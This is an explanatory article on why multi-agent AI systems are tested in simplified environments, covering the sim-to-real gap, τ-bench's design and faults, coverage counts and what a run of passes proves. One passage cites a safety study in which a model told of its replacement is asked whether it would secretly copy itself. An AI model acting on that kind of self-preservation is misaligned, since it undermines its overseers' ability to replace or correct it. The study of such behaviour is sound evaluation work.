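# Why multi-agent AI systems are tested in simplified environments, and what that means for deployment

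## Agents, test environments and the gap between test and use

Multi-agent AI systems are groups of AI agents that work together or deal with one another. Each agent is a program built around a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to read and write text. NIST, the US government's standards institute, noted in February 2026 that agents can already work for hours on their own, writing and debugging code, managing email and calendars, and shopping. Developers usually test such systems before use in an artificial setting with a fixed list of tasks and imitation software, where another language model often plays the customer. Once in use, the system deals with real customers, software that changes and fails, and agents that other companies run. It may do worse than it did in the test. Researchers call the difference the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics.

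### What an agent is and what it reads

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, reading inputs and calling tools, inside a program that runs it. A tool is any software, such as an order lookup or a payment system, that the model can set off by writing a request in an agreed format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the ordinary code around the model. The harness assembles the text the model reads, carries out the tool calls it writes, keeps a record and starts the next round. Without the harness, the model would produce one answer and stop.

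*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A test score may therefore no longer hold when the same model is used with a different harness.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another, whether or not one party runs them all. The agents may share a goal, or pursue their own goals and compete for limited resources, as the survey *From Individual to Society* (2024) notes.

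Suppose a retailer uses three agents to handle returns. The intake agent talks to customers, the policy agent checks each request against the retailer's rules, and the refund agent pays out. The retailer's suppliers have their own agents, which send messages about recalls, credits and replacement stock. A customer writes that a $140 coffee machine, bought five weeks ago, leaks. The intake agent asks for the order number, looks up the purchase and writes a summary. The policy agent finds that the 30-day limit on returns has passed but that the rules exempt faulty goods. The supplier's agent sends a message saying that the supplier will credit the retailer only if the customer ships the machine back. The refund agent reads all of this and either pays at once or waits for the parcel. The retailer controls only three of these four agents, but all four are part of the multi-agent system because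 the supplier's message can change what the refund agent does.

An agent's input is everything it reads while working: user messages, tool results, files, web pages and other agents' messages. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, gives a similarly broad list that includes the people whose instructions Claude follows, other humans in the conversation, AI agents negotiating for somebody else, documents, search results and tool results. Reports from subagents that Claude directs are also inputs, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information rather than as orders. At the returns desk, the policy agent's ruling is therefore an input to the refund agent, and a wrong ruling can mislead the refund agent as easily as a dishonest customer can.

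Agents in real use also receive many inputs at once, in no helpful order. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire version, the model is told in a few sentences that its company will replace it tomorrow, and is then asked whether it would secretly copy itself. In the version for a working agent, the news of the replacement is in one cheerful email about a product update, among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a file listing, and nothing marks it as important. Similarly, a supplier's message to the returns desk could contain one decisive condition among unimportant details.

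### Inside a test environment

A test environment is the artificial setting in which evaluators run a system, including the tasks, tools, users and scoring rule. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes such environments as dynamic systems that imitate a real situation, allow the agent a set of actions, and return observations and rewards.

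The retail setting in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is similar to the returns desk. It has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 13 tools, seven of which can change records, and there are 115 tasks. A second language model plays the customer, following written instructions.

Anthropic illustrates how such tests are scored with the example of a refund for a frustrated customer. A task sets the starting situation and the conditions for success, each attempt is a trial, and graders score the result. Some graders are code that checks whether the support ticket is closed, whether the refund has gone through, and whether the agent verified the customer's identity and paid no more than $100. Another is a language model that judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the decision clearly. Anthropic also separates what the agent wrote from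 the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. An agent that tells the customer "your refund is on its way" has failed the task if the database contains no refund.

Base reality is the actual world, as opposed to any simulated one. A refund call that changes an entry in a mock database during the test would take $140 out of the retailer's account in base reality. The agent can read and write the same words in both cases, but the incoming text has a different source and the agent's action has different effects.

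### States, observations, actions, transitions and rewards

Researchers describe the interaction between an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty.

1. The environment is in a state, s. At the returns desk the state includes the order record, the retailer's bank balance, the whereabouts of the coffee machine and whether it really leaks.
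2. The agent receives an observation, o, which usually shows only part of the state. The intake agent sees the complaint and the order record. It cannot see the leak.
3. The agent takes an action, a. It sends a message or calls a tool.
4. The environment moves to a new state, s′, with probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance of s′ given the old state and the action. This is the transition. After a refund call the money usually leaves the account, but now and then the payment service rejects the request.
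5. The environment returns a reward, r, a number for how well things went. A test might give 1 for a correct refund and 0 for anything else.

"Markov" refers to the assumption in step 4 that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In the basic model, the agent sees the whole state. When it sees only part of the state, as at the returns desk, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. Li and colleagues use this version for language-model agents. An agent that sees only part of the state has to choose its action based on the history, meaning all the observations, actions and rewards so far. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action. It is unrelated to the returns rules that the policy agent checks.

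A policy is better the more reward it collects on average. The usual measure is the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over all the ways a run could go, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three rounds from now counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. Many tests of agents use a simpler measure, the share of tasks the system completes.

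### When several agents act

With more than one agent, step 4 changes. The standard model is the stochastic game, also known as a Markov game, which *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces to work by Shapley in 1953 and Littman in 1994. All the agents act at once, and their actions together determine the odds for the next state:

P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Each agent then receives its own reward, which also depends on what everyone did. The definition in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the agents' objectives to compete. For instance, the supplier's agent may do best when the retailer bears the cost of the leak. Barres and colleagues use a related cooperative model for customer service, in which the customer and the agent are two players who take turns and share a single reward. A message from the customer is both the customer's action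 and the agent's next observation.

It follows that the other agents are part of each agent's environment. For two agents the algebra is short. To find what agent 1 can expect from an action, average over everything agent 2 might do:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summing over every action a₂

Suppose the refund agent submits a payment in the same round that the policy agent rules on the case. The payment needs approval, and the payment service completes 98% of approved payments. If the policy agent approves 90% of such cases, the customer gets the money with probability 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. If the retailer then moves the policy agent to a newer model that approves only 60%, the probability falls to about 0.59, even though the refund agent and the payment service haven't changed.

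*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as non-stationarity, meaning that the transitions one agent faces change whenever the other agents' policies change, even if the underlying environment stays the same. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that if an agent's partners are fixed, it faces an ordinary single-agent process. A test with frozen partner agents therefore avoids the difficulty of non-stationarity. The retailer can freeze its own three agents after testing them, but it can't freeze the suppliers' agents.

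### The sim-to-real gap

Roboticists faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. They train and test robots in simulators because real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, but the behaviour does not carry over to the real world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, start from the premise that no simulator is perfect. Real joints bend and battery voltage drops under load. Simulated people are much simpler than real ones, typically following preset motions with a few basic reactions. A robot can also score well by exploiting errors in the simulator.

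Their survey distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how one policy scores in the two. An agent that copes well with differences between environments can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap, so a test environment can be useful without copying the world in every detail.

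"Sim-to-real gap" here means the difference in scores. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define it as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

or, in words, score in simulation minus score in reality. The symbol ψ stands for any measure of performance, provided that the evaluator applies it identically on both sides. If the returns desk settled 92% of test cases correctly and 80% of real ones, G would be 12 percentage points. A negative G would mean that the desk did better in use than in the test. (Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value, which loses that information.)

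In June 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed the sim-to-real gap as a common frame for agents built on language models in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*. They argued that the field was treating unreliable agents as a new problem, although robotics already had the concepts and some of the remedies. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had already applied the term to simulated users. Liu and colleagues added a classification of the gap's causes by element of the decision process: observation, action, transition and reward.

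A gap in observation occurs when an agent on the live desk receives input that the test never contained. Test customers might write tidy English and give the order number when asked, while real customers make typos, raise two complaints at once and send photos of crumpled receipts that text-recognition software misreads. Liu and colleagues pay particular attention to language. For example, an agent may understand a complaint written in Spanish and pick the right tool, but the call fails because the agent fills in the reason for the return in Spanish and the software accepts only English.

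An agent's possible actions differ between test and use when its tools differ. The test desk may have one refund tool, while the retailer's live software has a card refund, a store credit and an old refund function that nobody removed, all with similar names. Delays can differ too, so an action that takes effect instantly in the test may take two days in the live software.

Test and live environments can also differ in what happens after an action. A mock database typically responds immediately and correctly. A live payment service can time out after it has already moved the money, and an agent that treats the error as a failed payment will pay the customer twice. Other agents are also part of this gap, though Liu and colleagues start from a single-agent process and don't give them a separate heading. If a supplier's agent tightens its terms overnight, the same request from the returns desk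 leads to a different result. The desk receives the supplier's messages as observations, and the supplier's reactions are part of the transition.

Reward is a difficult case because the test gives 1 for a correct refund, while the retailer also cares about computing bills, courier costs and whether the customer waited forty minutes. Liu and colleagues point out that agents ignore latency and financial cost when their training rewards only accuracy. The formula can miss these costs and delays because ψ has to be the same measure on both sides. If the retailer counts only correct refunds, G could be zero while the desk loses money. To detect the loss, the retailer would have to include those costs in ψ and record them in the test as well.

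The four sources also interact. Da and colleagues note that a delayed action changes the reward that follows it, so a tester cannot add up four separate gaps to get G, or work backwards from G to its cause. Liu and colleagues recommend changing the test in controlled ways instead, such as adding typos to a customer's message without changing the correct action.

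## Why test environments are kept small

A tester who wants to change one thing and keep the rest constant has to control the whole environment, which is easier when the environment is small. Li and colleagues name cost, safety and privacy as reasons why developers replace real settings with simulated ones, and add that events in a real setting never repeat exactly. Designers also leave things out because software must be able to score the result and the tester must be able to tell what caused it.

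### What each requirement leaves out

A retailer comparing two versions of its returns desk needs to test both with the same customers, records and software, which is difficult with live services. *DynSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for judging agents stage by stage, uses 509 scenarios whose tools all run locally, because outside services go down, change their data formats, respond slowly and limit the number of requests. Local tools give every agent the same conditions, but the tests then leave out the outages and format changes that the live desk will encounter.

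Two runs can differ even when the environment is frozen. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that the same model can give different answers to the same text on different serving software, and that a small early difference can change later tool calls. Testers therefore repeat tasks. Barres and colleagues ran each task four times, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

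Automatic scoring requires a right answer that a program can look up. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a generator that builds a simulated company and keeps a task only if it is tied to a recorded fact in that company. An automatic check then confirms that every request includes the details its answer depends on, such as the recipients or the document to update. Real colleagues often leave such details out. A message like "can you sort this one out the way we did last time?" would be hard to fit into such a test, as would a request with several equally good answers.

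Money and time limit how many tasks a developer can run and who plays the customer. In mid-2025, with GPT-4.1 in both roles, Barres and colleagues paid an average of 8.6 cents per task for the agent and 5.9 cents for the simulated customer. One pass over their 279 tasks cost about $40, so four passes with each of four models would cost about $640. Using real people takes far more time. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play the customer in similar retail tasks and allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four of them. At that rate, a single pass over 115 tasks would take 17 to 19 hours of a person's time, while the simulated customer would cost less than $7. The study used 18 of the tasks and found that success rates with people differed from those with simulated customers.

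Tests also have to protect outsiders from an agent's mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents in training cannot safely learn by trial and error on production databases, live websites or financial services. Evaluation poses a similar problem, since the tester may learn that an agent is unsafe only after it has sent an email or moved money. A simulated bank avoids harm to real customers, but it also leaves out customers who would notice a wrong payment and dispute it the following week.

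Privacy concerns keep real records out of test environments, so developers use invented ones. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests whether banking agents can resist fraudsters, has a database of 125 fictional customers with 126 bank accounts, or about one account each. Invented records contain only the duplicates, old addresses and half-finished cases that somebody thought to include, and quality checks can make them even tidier. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues generated 2,868 business documents and recordings from written rules for τ^τ-bench, a benchmark released in September 2026. They then removed any amount, date or policy claim that neither the rules nor the database supported, although a real company's archive is full of such unsupported claims.

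The last requirement is to isolate the cause of a difference in scores. Zhu and colleagues argue that if two models score 62 and 58, the difference is evidence about the models only when both had the same prompts, memory, tool formats, environment and budget. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) gives every model the same harness and tools across its 191 tasks. The drawback is that no model gets the harness its developer would have tuned for it. By the same logic, a multi-agent test must also keep the partner agents fixed.

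### τ-bench taken apart

τ-bench has most of these omissions. The customer-service company Sierra launched it in June 2024, and it became a standard test for agents that deal with customers. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each combining a fixed database, a written company policy, a set of tools and a customer played by a language model.

In one airline example, the customer is instructed to ask the agent to move a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the same day or, if it can't, to cancel and rebook. The policy forbids changing a basic economy ticket, and forbids cancelling one more than 24 hours after booking. The agent finds that the ticket is basic economy and was booked 21 hours ago, so it should refuse the change but may cancel the ticket. The test's clock always reads 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. If the clock ran, the agent would have to refuse the cancellation too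 after three more hours.

The scoring rule has two parts, as Seshadri and colleagues describe it. The final database must be identical to one expected state, and the agent's messages must contain the required information, which a program checks by searching for the expected strings of text. Writing D for the first check and I for the second, each worth 1 or 0, the score is

r = D × I

so an agent that makes the right booking but forgets to state the price the customer asked for gets nothing.

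Each design choice shuts out conditions that a real airline or shop would face:

- The database changes only when the agent calls a tool. No other traveller takes the last seat during the conversation, and no employee corrects the record.
- The policy arrives complete, in the agent's instructions. The agent never has to hunt for a rule, choose between two versions of it or ask a manager what it means.
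- The customer can only talk. Barres and colleagues note that the test's writers word the customer's instructions carefully so that each task has a single, solvable path. Real customers have no such script, and they may also need to do something themselves, such as restart a phone.
- The pass rule accepts one ending. If the traveller would happily have taken a voucher, an agent that issued one still fails. A slow or rude agent can pass.
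- One agent handles the whole case. The returns desk's policy agent and the supplier's agent have no counterpart.

Even a test this small is hard to get right. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists known faults in 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. An agent that reads the policy correctly can fail a task whose answer key is wrong. Sierra has since corrected tasks in all three of its older domains, partly in response to an audit by Amazon.

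Barres and colleagues used a program to assemble their telecom tasks from tested parts. One function creates a fault, for example by switching a simulated phone to airplane mode. Another repairs it, and a third checks that the phone has service again. The program confirms that the check passes only after all the repairs are made. The researchers combined 15 groups of these parts into 2,285 tasks, then selected 114 with a balanced mix of problems and difficulty. The method guarantees a correct answer key, but only for faults that someone has built as a part.

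The same design made the simulated customer more reliable. Reviewers found customer errors in 16% of conversations in the telecom tasks, where the customer works a mock phone with a fixed set of functions, and in 40% of those in the retail tasks, where the customer follows only written instructions. Barres and colleagues attribute the improvement to tighter constraints on what the customer can do. Loosening those constraints to make the customer more lifelike may therefore cause more failures that are not the agent's fault.

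### Current environments

Newer environments add some of what τ-bench left out. In March 2026 Barres and colleagues at Sierra released τ³-bench, which adds spoken calls with background noise and interruptions, and a banking domain where the agent has to find the rules among 698 documents. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks for τ³-bench. *Bank-World* (2026) has agents investigate and alter a bank's records, and half of its tasks include a simulated manager who can revise instructions and grant or refuse permissions. *ARE* (2025) introduced Gaia2, a simulated mobile-phone world in which events occur while the agent is working and other agents can stand in for apps such as shopping or email. In τ^τ-bench the agent under test has to build a customer-service agent from a business's records, and simulated customers then test it.

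| Environment | Tasks | Tools | Agents | Data | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (2026) | 375 | 12 or 13 for the agent in each of the three older domains | One | Frozen at the start, changed by tool calls | Simulated |
| τ^τ-bench (2026) | 53 | A coding workspace and the client's software interface, with planted faults in some tasks | One developer agent and the agent it builds | Frozen, no internet | Simulated client and customers |
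| *Bank-World* | 50 | Banking and workplace tools | One | Simulated records that keep the agent's changes | Simulated manager in 25 tasks, no further user messages in the rest |
| Gaia2 (2025) | 800, or 1,120 with variants | 101 in each simulated world | One, with other agents playing apps in some variants | Simulated, with events during the task | Simulated |

None of the four environments uses real customers or a live service. Only Gaia2 includes other agents for the tested agent to work with, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that existing environments are poorly suited to multi-agent systems.

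### Realism against reproducibility

The more closely an environment follows the real world, the harder it is to run the same test twice. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two tests of web research. BrowseComp has no fixed collection of pages, so a score depends on the search service and the state of the web that day. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed set of checked documents, which makes scores easier to compare, but its agents never encounter pages that have disappeared. *AgentGym2* (2026) leans towards realism by giving agents the entire internet, although its designers first repaired the bugs in the tools.

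A fixed test also becomes less useful once its rules are public, because a model may have learned them in training and could then answer from memory without reading the policy. For τ^τ-bench, Shi and colleagues rebranded the airline and retail companies and replaced every value in their policies. They also wrote a second set of 53 tasks to keep private.

By scripting changes to a test environment, designers can test how agents handle change and still repeat the test exactly, which they could not do with a supplier's software update. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) describes a program that takes a simulated shop or airline through four versions, adding a capability, rearranging how the agent reaches information and then removing a capability. This produced 200 versions of the shop and 20 of the airline. In *Gaia2* (2026), the world changes independently of what the agent does, and the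 agent has to meet time limits. However, a script contains only the changes its writer foresaw.

A repeatable result can also be specific to the environment that produced it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 safety tests for agents, most of them sandboxed, meaning closed off from real systems. They also ran twelve models on four of the tests and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). W was 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement. Some disagreement is expected because the four tests cover three kinds of risk, but a model's rank on one of these tests is still a poor guide to its rank on another.

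### What control makes visible

The best argument for small environments is that they can show what caused a failure. Suppose the returns desk settled 80% of its cases in November with an old model and 76% in January with a new one. Suppose also that January's cases were harder, because of broken Christmas presents, and that the old model would have settled only 70% of them. Then

76 − 80 = (76 − 70) + (70 − 80) = 6 − 10 = −4

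The first bracket is the effect of the new model, and the second is the effect of the harder cases. The new model is 6 points better, but the retailer sees a fall of 4 points because the cases got harder. It can't observe the old model's 70% on January's cases, because the old model never worked on them. In a frozen test, both models get the same cases, so the second bracket is zero.

Barres and colleagues used this kind of control to find out why agents failed at telephone support. In one condition, the agent got a written summary of the problem and all the tools, including those on the customer's phone. In the normal condition, it had to talk the simulated customer through the steps. Having to guide the customer lowered the share of tasks solved by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, both models from 2025. In a third condition, the agent still had to guide the customer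 but was given the correct sequence of steps. Both models scored higher than in the normal condition, and o4-mini improved more, so working out what to do was also part of the difficulty. A phone company can't remove the customer from a real call to test whether its agent could have solved the problem alone.

The banking tasks in τ³-bench allowed a similar comparison. GPT-5.2, the best model when the benchmark was released in March 2026, solved about 25% of them. When the testers gave models exactly the documents each task required, the best result rose to 40%. Better search would therefore have fixed only some of the failures.

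Field trials can isolate causes too, if the retailer randomly assigns each incoming case to the old or the new model during the same weeks. This works less well when other agents adapt. If the new model accepts suppliers' conditions too readily and a supplier's agent starts demanding more, the old model faces those demands too, so the comparison no longer shows what either model would do alone.

Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled test to a wind tunnel. Engineers can put two wing shapes in the same airflow and trust the difference they measure, but that difference may not hold in conditions they did not test.

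### The argument against closed tasks

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* that most multi-agent simulations stifle emergent behaviour by giving agents predefined tasks, a closed world and narrow measures of success. Emergent behaviour, such as forming coalitions, renegotiating values or breaking institutions, comes from the interaction of agents and is not designed into any one of them. It develops as agents change their surroundings and are changed by them in turn. A fixed task cuts this process short, and a scoring rule with one expected ending cannot credit or even record an unexpected outcome. Chen, Badshah and colleagues conclude that designers should treat unpredictability as a goal, and predict that within a decade open-ended simulations will overtake static benchmarks as the leading way to test adaptive AI.

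They write about simulating whole societies, and a returns desk has much less need for agents that invent new institutions. They also base their argument on a review of other people's work and report no experiment that runs the same agents in both a closed and an open setting. They don't have a finished alternative either, since they list evaluating unexpected behaviour among the field's unsolved problems.

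The criticism still applies to ordinary business systems whenever agents meet repeatedly. Gaia2 runs each scenario independently, so nothing carries over from one to the next. At the real returns desk, a supplier's agent with a memory could learn over a few hundred cases that the refund agent gives in after a third refusal. Each case might look acceptable on its own, and a test that starts fresh each time would never show the pattern.

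Zhu and colleagues partly answer the complaint that sandboxes are unlike real life. They say a fair comparison needs matched starting conditions and rules, but the runs may take different courses. By that standard, the retailer could put its three agents and a simulated supplier through several hundred linked cases and let them keep their memories. It could repeat the whole sequence from the same starting point with both the old model and the new one. The runs would diverge, but the retailer could see whether the supplier's terms got tougher more often with one model than with the other.

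## How much of the possible input a test covers, and what a pass rate proves

A test of several hundred linked cases would be long by current standards, but the returns desk could receive far more kinds of case than that. A tester who runs 165 cases without a failure still learns something about the desk, and can use probability theory to calculate how much.

### Counting the possible inputs

Suppose that ten factors can change what the desk should do. They might be the reason for the return, the type of product, its age, the payment method, the customer's language, the courier, the order's status, the supplier's terms, earlier claims by the same customer and the state of the payment software. If each factor has five possible values, the number of different cases is

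5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

A test with 165 tasks, as many as τ-bench has, can include at most 0.0017% of them.

Conversations add many more possibilities. If the customer sends ten messages, each chosen from only 20 options, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible conversations. Testing them all at one per second would take more than 300,000 years.

With several agents, timing matters as well. Suppose three agents each take five actions, always in the same order, but nothing fixes how one agent's actions fall between the others'. Fifteen actions can occur in 15! orders. Dividing by 5! for each agent removes the orders that would shuffle that agent's own actions:

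15! / (5!)³ = 756,756

Most of these orderings lead to the same result, but if the refund agent pays before the supplier's message arrives, the retailer may lose its credit for the coffee machine.

The last count concerns who takes part. Suppose the retailer's partners use 20 types of agent, and a complicated return involves four of them, possibly including two of the same type. The number of possible groups is

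(20 + 4 − 1)! / (4! × 19!) = 8,855

Any group of partners could be involved in any kind of case, so the counts multiply. The ten factors and the partner groups alone give about 86 billion combinations.

### Covering pairs and triples instead

Testers of ordinary software have long had the same problem, and one method they use is combinatorial, or t-way, testing. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a tutorial published by NIST, is based on the observation that most failures depend on only one or a few settings. In one of its examples, a program fails only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Any test that combines those two conditions will find the fault, whatever the program's other settings are.

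The tester therefore chooses a small number t and builds a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors occurs at least once. The set can be small because each test covers many combinations at once. A single case at the returns desk, with its ten factors, covers 45 pairs of values. Kuhn and colleagues describe a panel with 34 on/off switches, which has 17 billion possible settings. For that panel, 33 tests cover every combination of settings of any three switches, and 85 cover every combination for any four.

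For the returns desk the figures are as follows. The last column assumes that the tester picks 165 cases completely at random.

| Factors combined (t) | Combinations of values to cover | Fewest tests that could cover them | Share covered by 165 random cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 | 73% |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 | 23% |
| 10 (the whole case) | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 0.0017% |

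The same 165 cases thus cover nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on how many factors have to combine before the desk fails.

The third column is a lower limit, and real covering arrays are often larger. For ten factors with six values each, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 3,713 tests that covers every combination of values for any four factors, while the lower limit is 1,296. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the number of tests needed to cover all combinations of t factors grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, for n factors with v values each. Adding a factor therefore adds few tests, but dividing each factor into more values adds many, and they recommend no more than eight to ten values per factor.

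The method relies on what they call the interaction rule, which is that single factors or pairs cause most failures, and larger combinations cause progressively fewer. In failure records from a NASA database application, single factors triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. In the records for the medical devices, browser and server they also list, no failure needed more than four to six factors. They call these results interesting but not conclusive, and warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more.

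All of those records come from conventional programs, where a programmer has written conditions such as "pressure below 10" into the code. A language model has no such list of conditions. Whether the refund agent notices that the supplier wants the machine back could depend on a combination of the message's wording, its position among other messages and the length of the conversation so far. *TestifAI* (2026), which covers deep-learning systems in general, says that researchers have used combinatorial methods to generate varied test inputs for such systems, but that it is still hard to predict how a model behaves when many perturbations combine.

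A tester also has to know the factors in advance. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods require the range of possible behaviour to be bounded, so that a sample can represent the whole. Agents make this condition harder to meet because they choose their own sources, act on their surroundings and carry memories from one session to the next. If the refund agent remembers a dispute with one supplier, that memory is an eleventh factor, and the tester may not know about it.

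Some researchers measure coverage of the agent's behaviour instead of its inputs. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes five measures, covering tools, paths, states, boundary cases and models. Tool coverage, the simplest, is the number of tools the agent used during testing divided by the number it has. If the tests trigger three of an agent's ten tools, the coverage is 0.30, and the seven unused tools might contain unnoticed faults. However, one trivial call to a tool counts as much as a hundred varied ones. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough, and that practitioners decide project by project. It suggests also measuring coverage of memory states and of how agents delegate work to one another.

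### Why the raw counts exaggerate

The large numbers above give every combination equal weight. A retailer could reasonably object that most combinations are equivalent or too rare to matter much, and that a language model can handle cases it has never seen.

Testers avoid repeating equivalent inputs by partitioning, or dividing a factor's values into groups that the system should treat alike. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a program that controls access to a building during office hours, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. The program should treat 4:00 a.m. and 7:03 a.m. identically, so a tester can replace the 1,440 minutes of the day with eight times, most of them at or next to a boundary. Likewise, purchases made 3 and 17 days ago are equivalent under a 30-day limit, and the useful tests are at days 29, 30 and 31. Partitioning works well for the written policy, but two messages that mean the same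 to the retailer may affect the model differently.

The problem shrinks further because some combinations are much more common than others. Suppose that each of the ten factors has one usual value, found in 80% of cases, that the other four values share the remaining cases equally, and that the factors vary independently. Then 88% of the desk's cases depart from the usual values in at most three factors. These cases involve only 8,441 combinations, less than 0.1% of the total. The other 12% are spread across some 9.76 million combinations, each negligible on its own, and most of these will never reach the desk.

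Generalisation is the strongest part of the objection. An agent that correctly handles a leaking coffee machine will probably handle a leaking kettle too, even if no test included a kettle. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why engineers can't assume this of ordinary software. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program can give the right output for two inputs and a wrong one for an input between them. Language models seem to generalise much better in most cases, though small changes in wording sometimes make them fail.

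The number of untested combinations is therefore a poor measure of risk. Risk depends more on how often the desk receives inputs that differ from those in the test, and how much they differ. A new mixture of familiar details may do no harm, but if a supplier's agent starts sending its terms as an image, that could cause problems in every case involving that agent.

### What a run of passes shows

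If the retailer can draw test cases at random from the desk's real work, it no longer has to count combinations. An opinion poll works the same way, since its accuracy depends mainly on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Let p be the probability that the desk fails on a randomly drawn case. If the cases are independent, the chance of passing n of them in a row is

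(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a perfect run becomes. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a perfect run reasonably well, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%. For 165 cases:

(1 − p)¹⁶⁵ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/165) ≈ 0.018

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 1.8%. If the desk failed more often than that, fewer than one in twenty such tests would end without a failure. A perfect score is compatible with about 18 failures per 1,000 customers.

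A shortcut gives almost the same answer. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A single failure among 165 cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.8% to about 2.8%.

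*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates.

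Estimating the failure rate takes more testing than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true rate requires observing about 96 failures, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. Observing that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the returns desk fails on 1% of cases, the same precision requires about 9,600 cases, many more than any of the customer-service tests described so far contains.

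Aircraft software has even stricter requirements. In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. The expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. They allow one exception in principle, for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can be run quickly in tests. A returns desk is closer to that exception than an aircraft is, because a simulated customer can reply at once, while a real one may take a day.

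Money is no longer the main obstacle to long tests. At the prices Barres and colleagues paid in mid-2025, 300,000 simulated cases would cost about $43,500. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends on whether the test software and the answer key can be trusted. If the scoring program wrongly passes one bad refund in 1,000, no number of cases can show that the desk fails less often than 1 in 100,000. The 300,000 cases also have to be independent draws, which running the same 165 tasks 1,818 times would not provide.

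Evidence from outside the test can help, but it needs to be strong. A Bayesian analysis combines what an observer believed beforehand with what the test showed. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who begins with no idea of a system's reliability, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. They also consider a developer whose method has succeeded in n projects out of n. Starting from ignorance, the expected chance of success in the next project is

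(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After nine agents succeed, the tenth therefore has a 10/11 chance of succeeding, or about 91%. This is good news for the retailer, but nine successes are too few to support a claim of one failure in 100,000.

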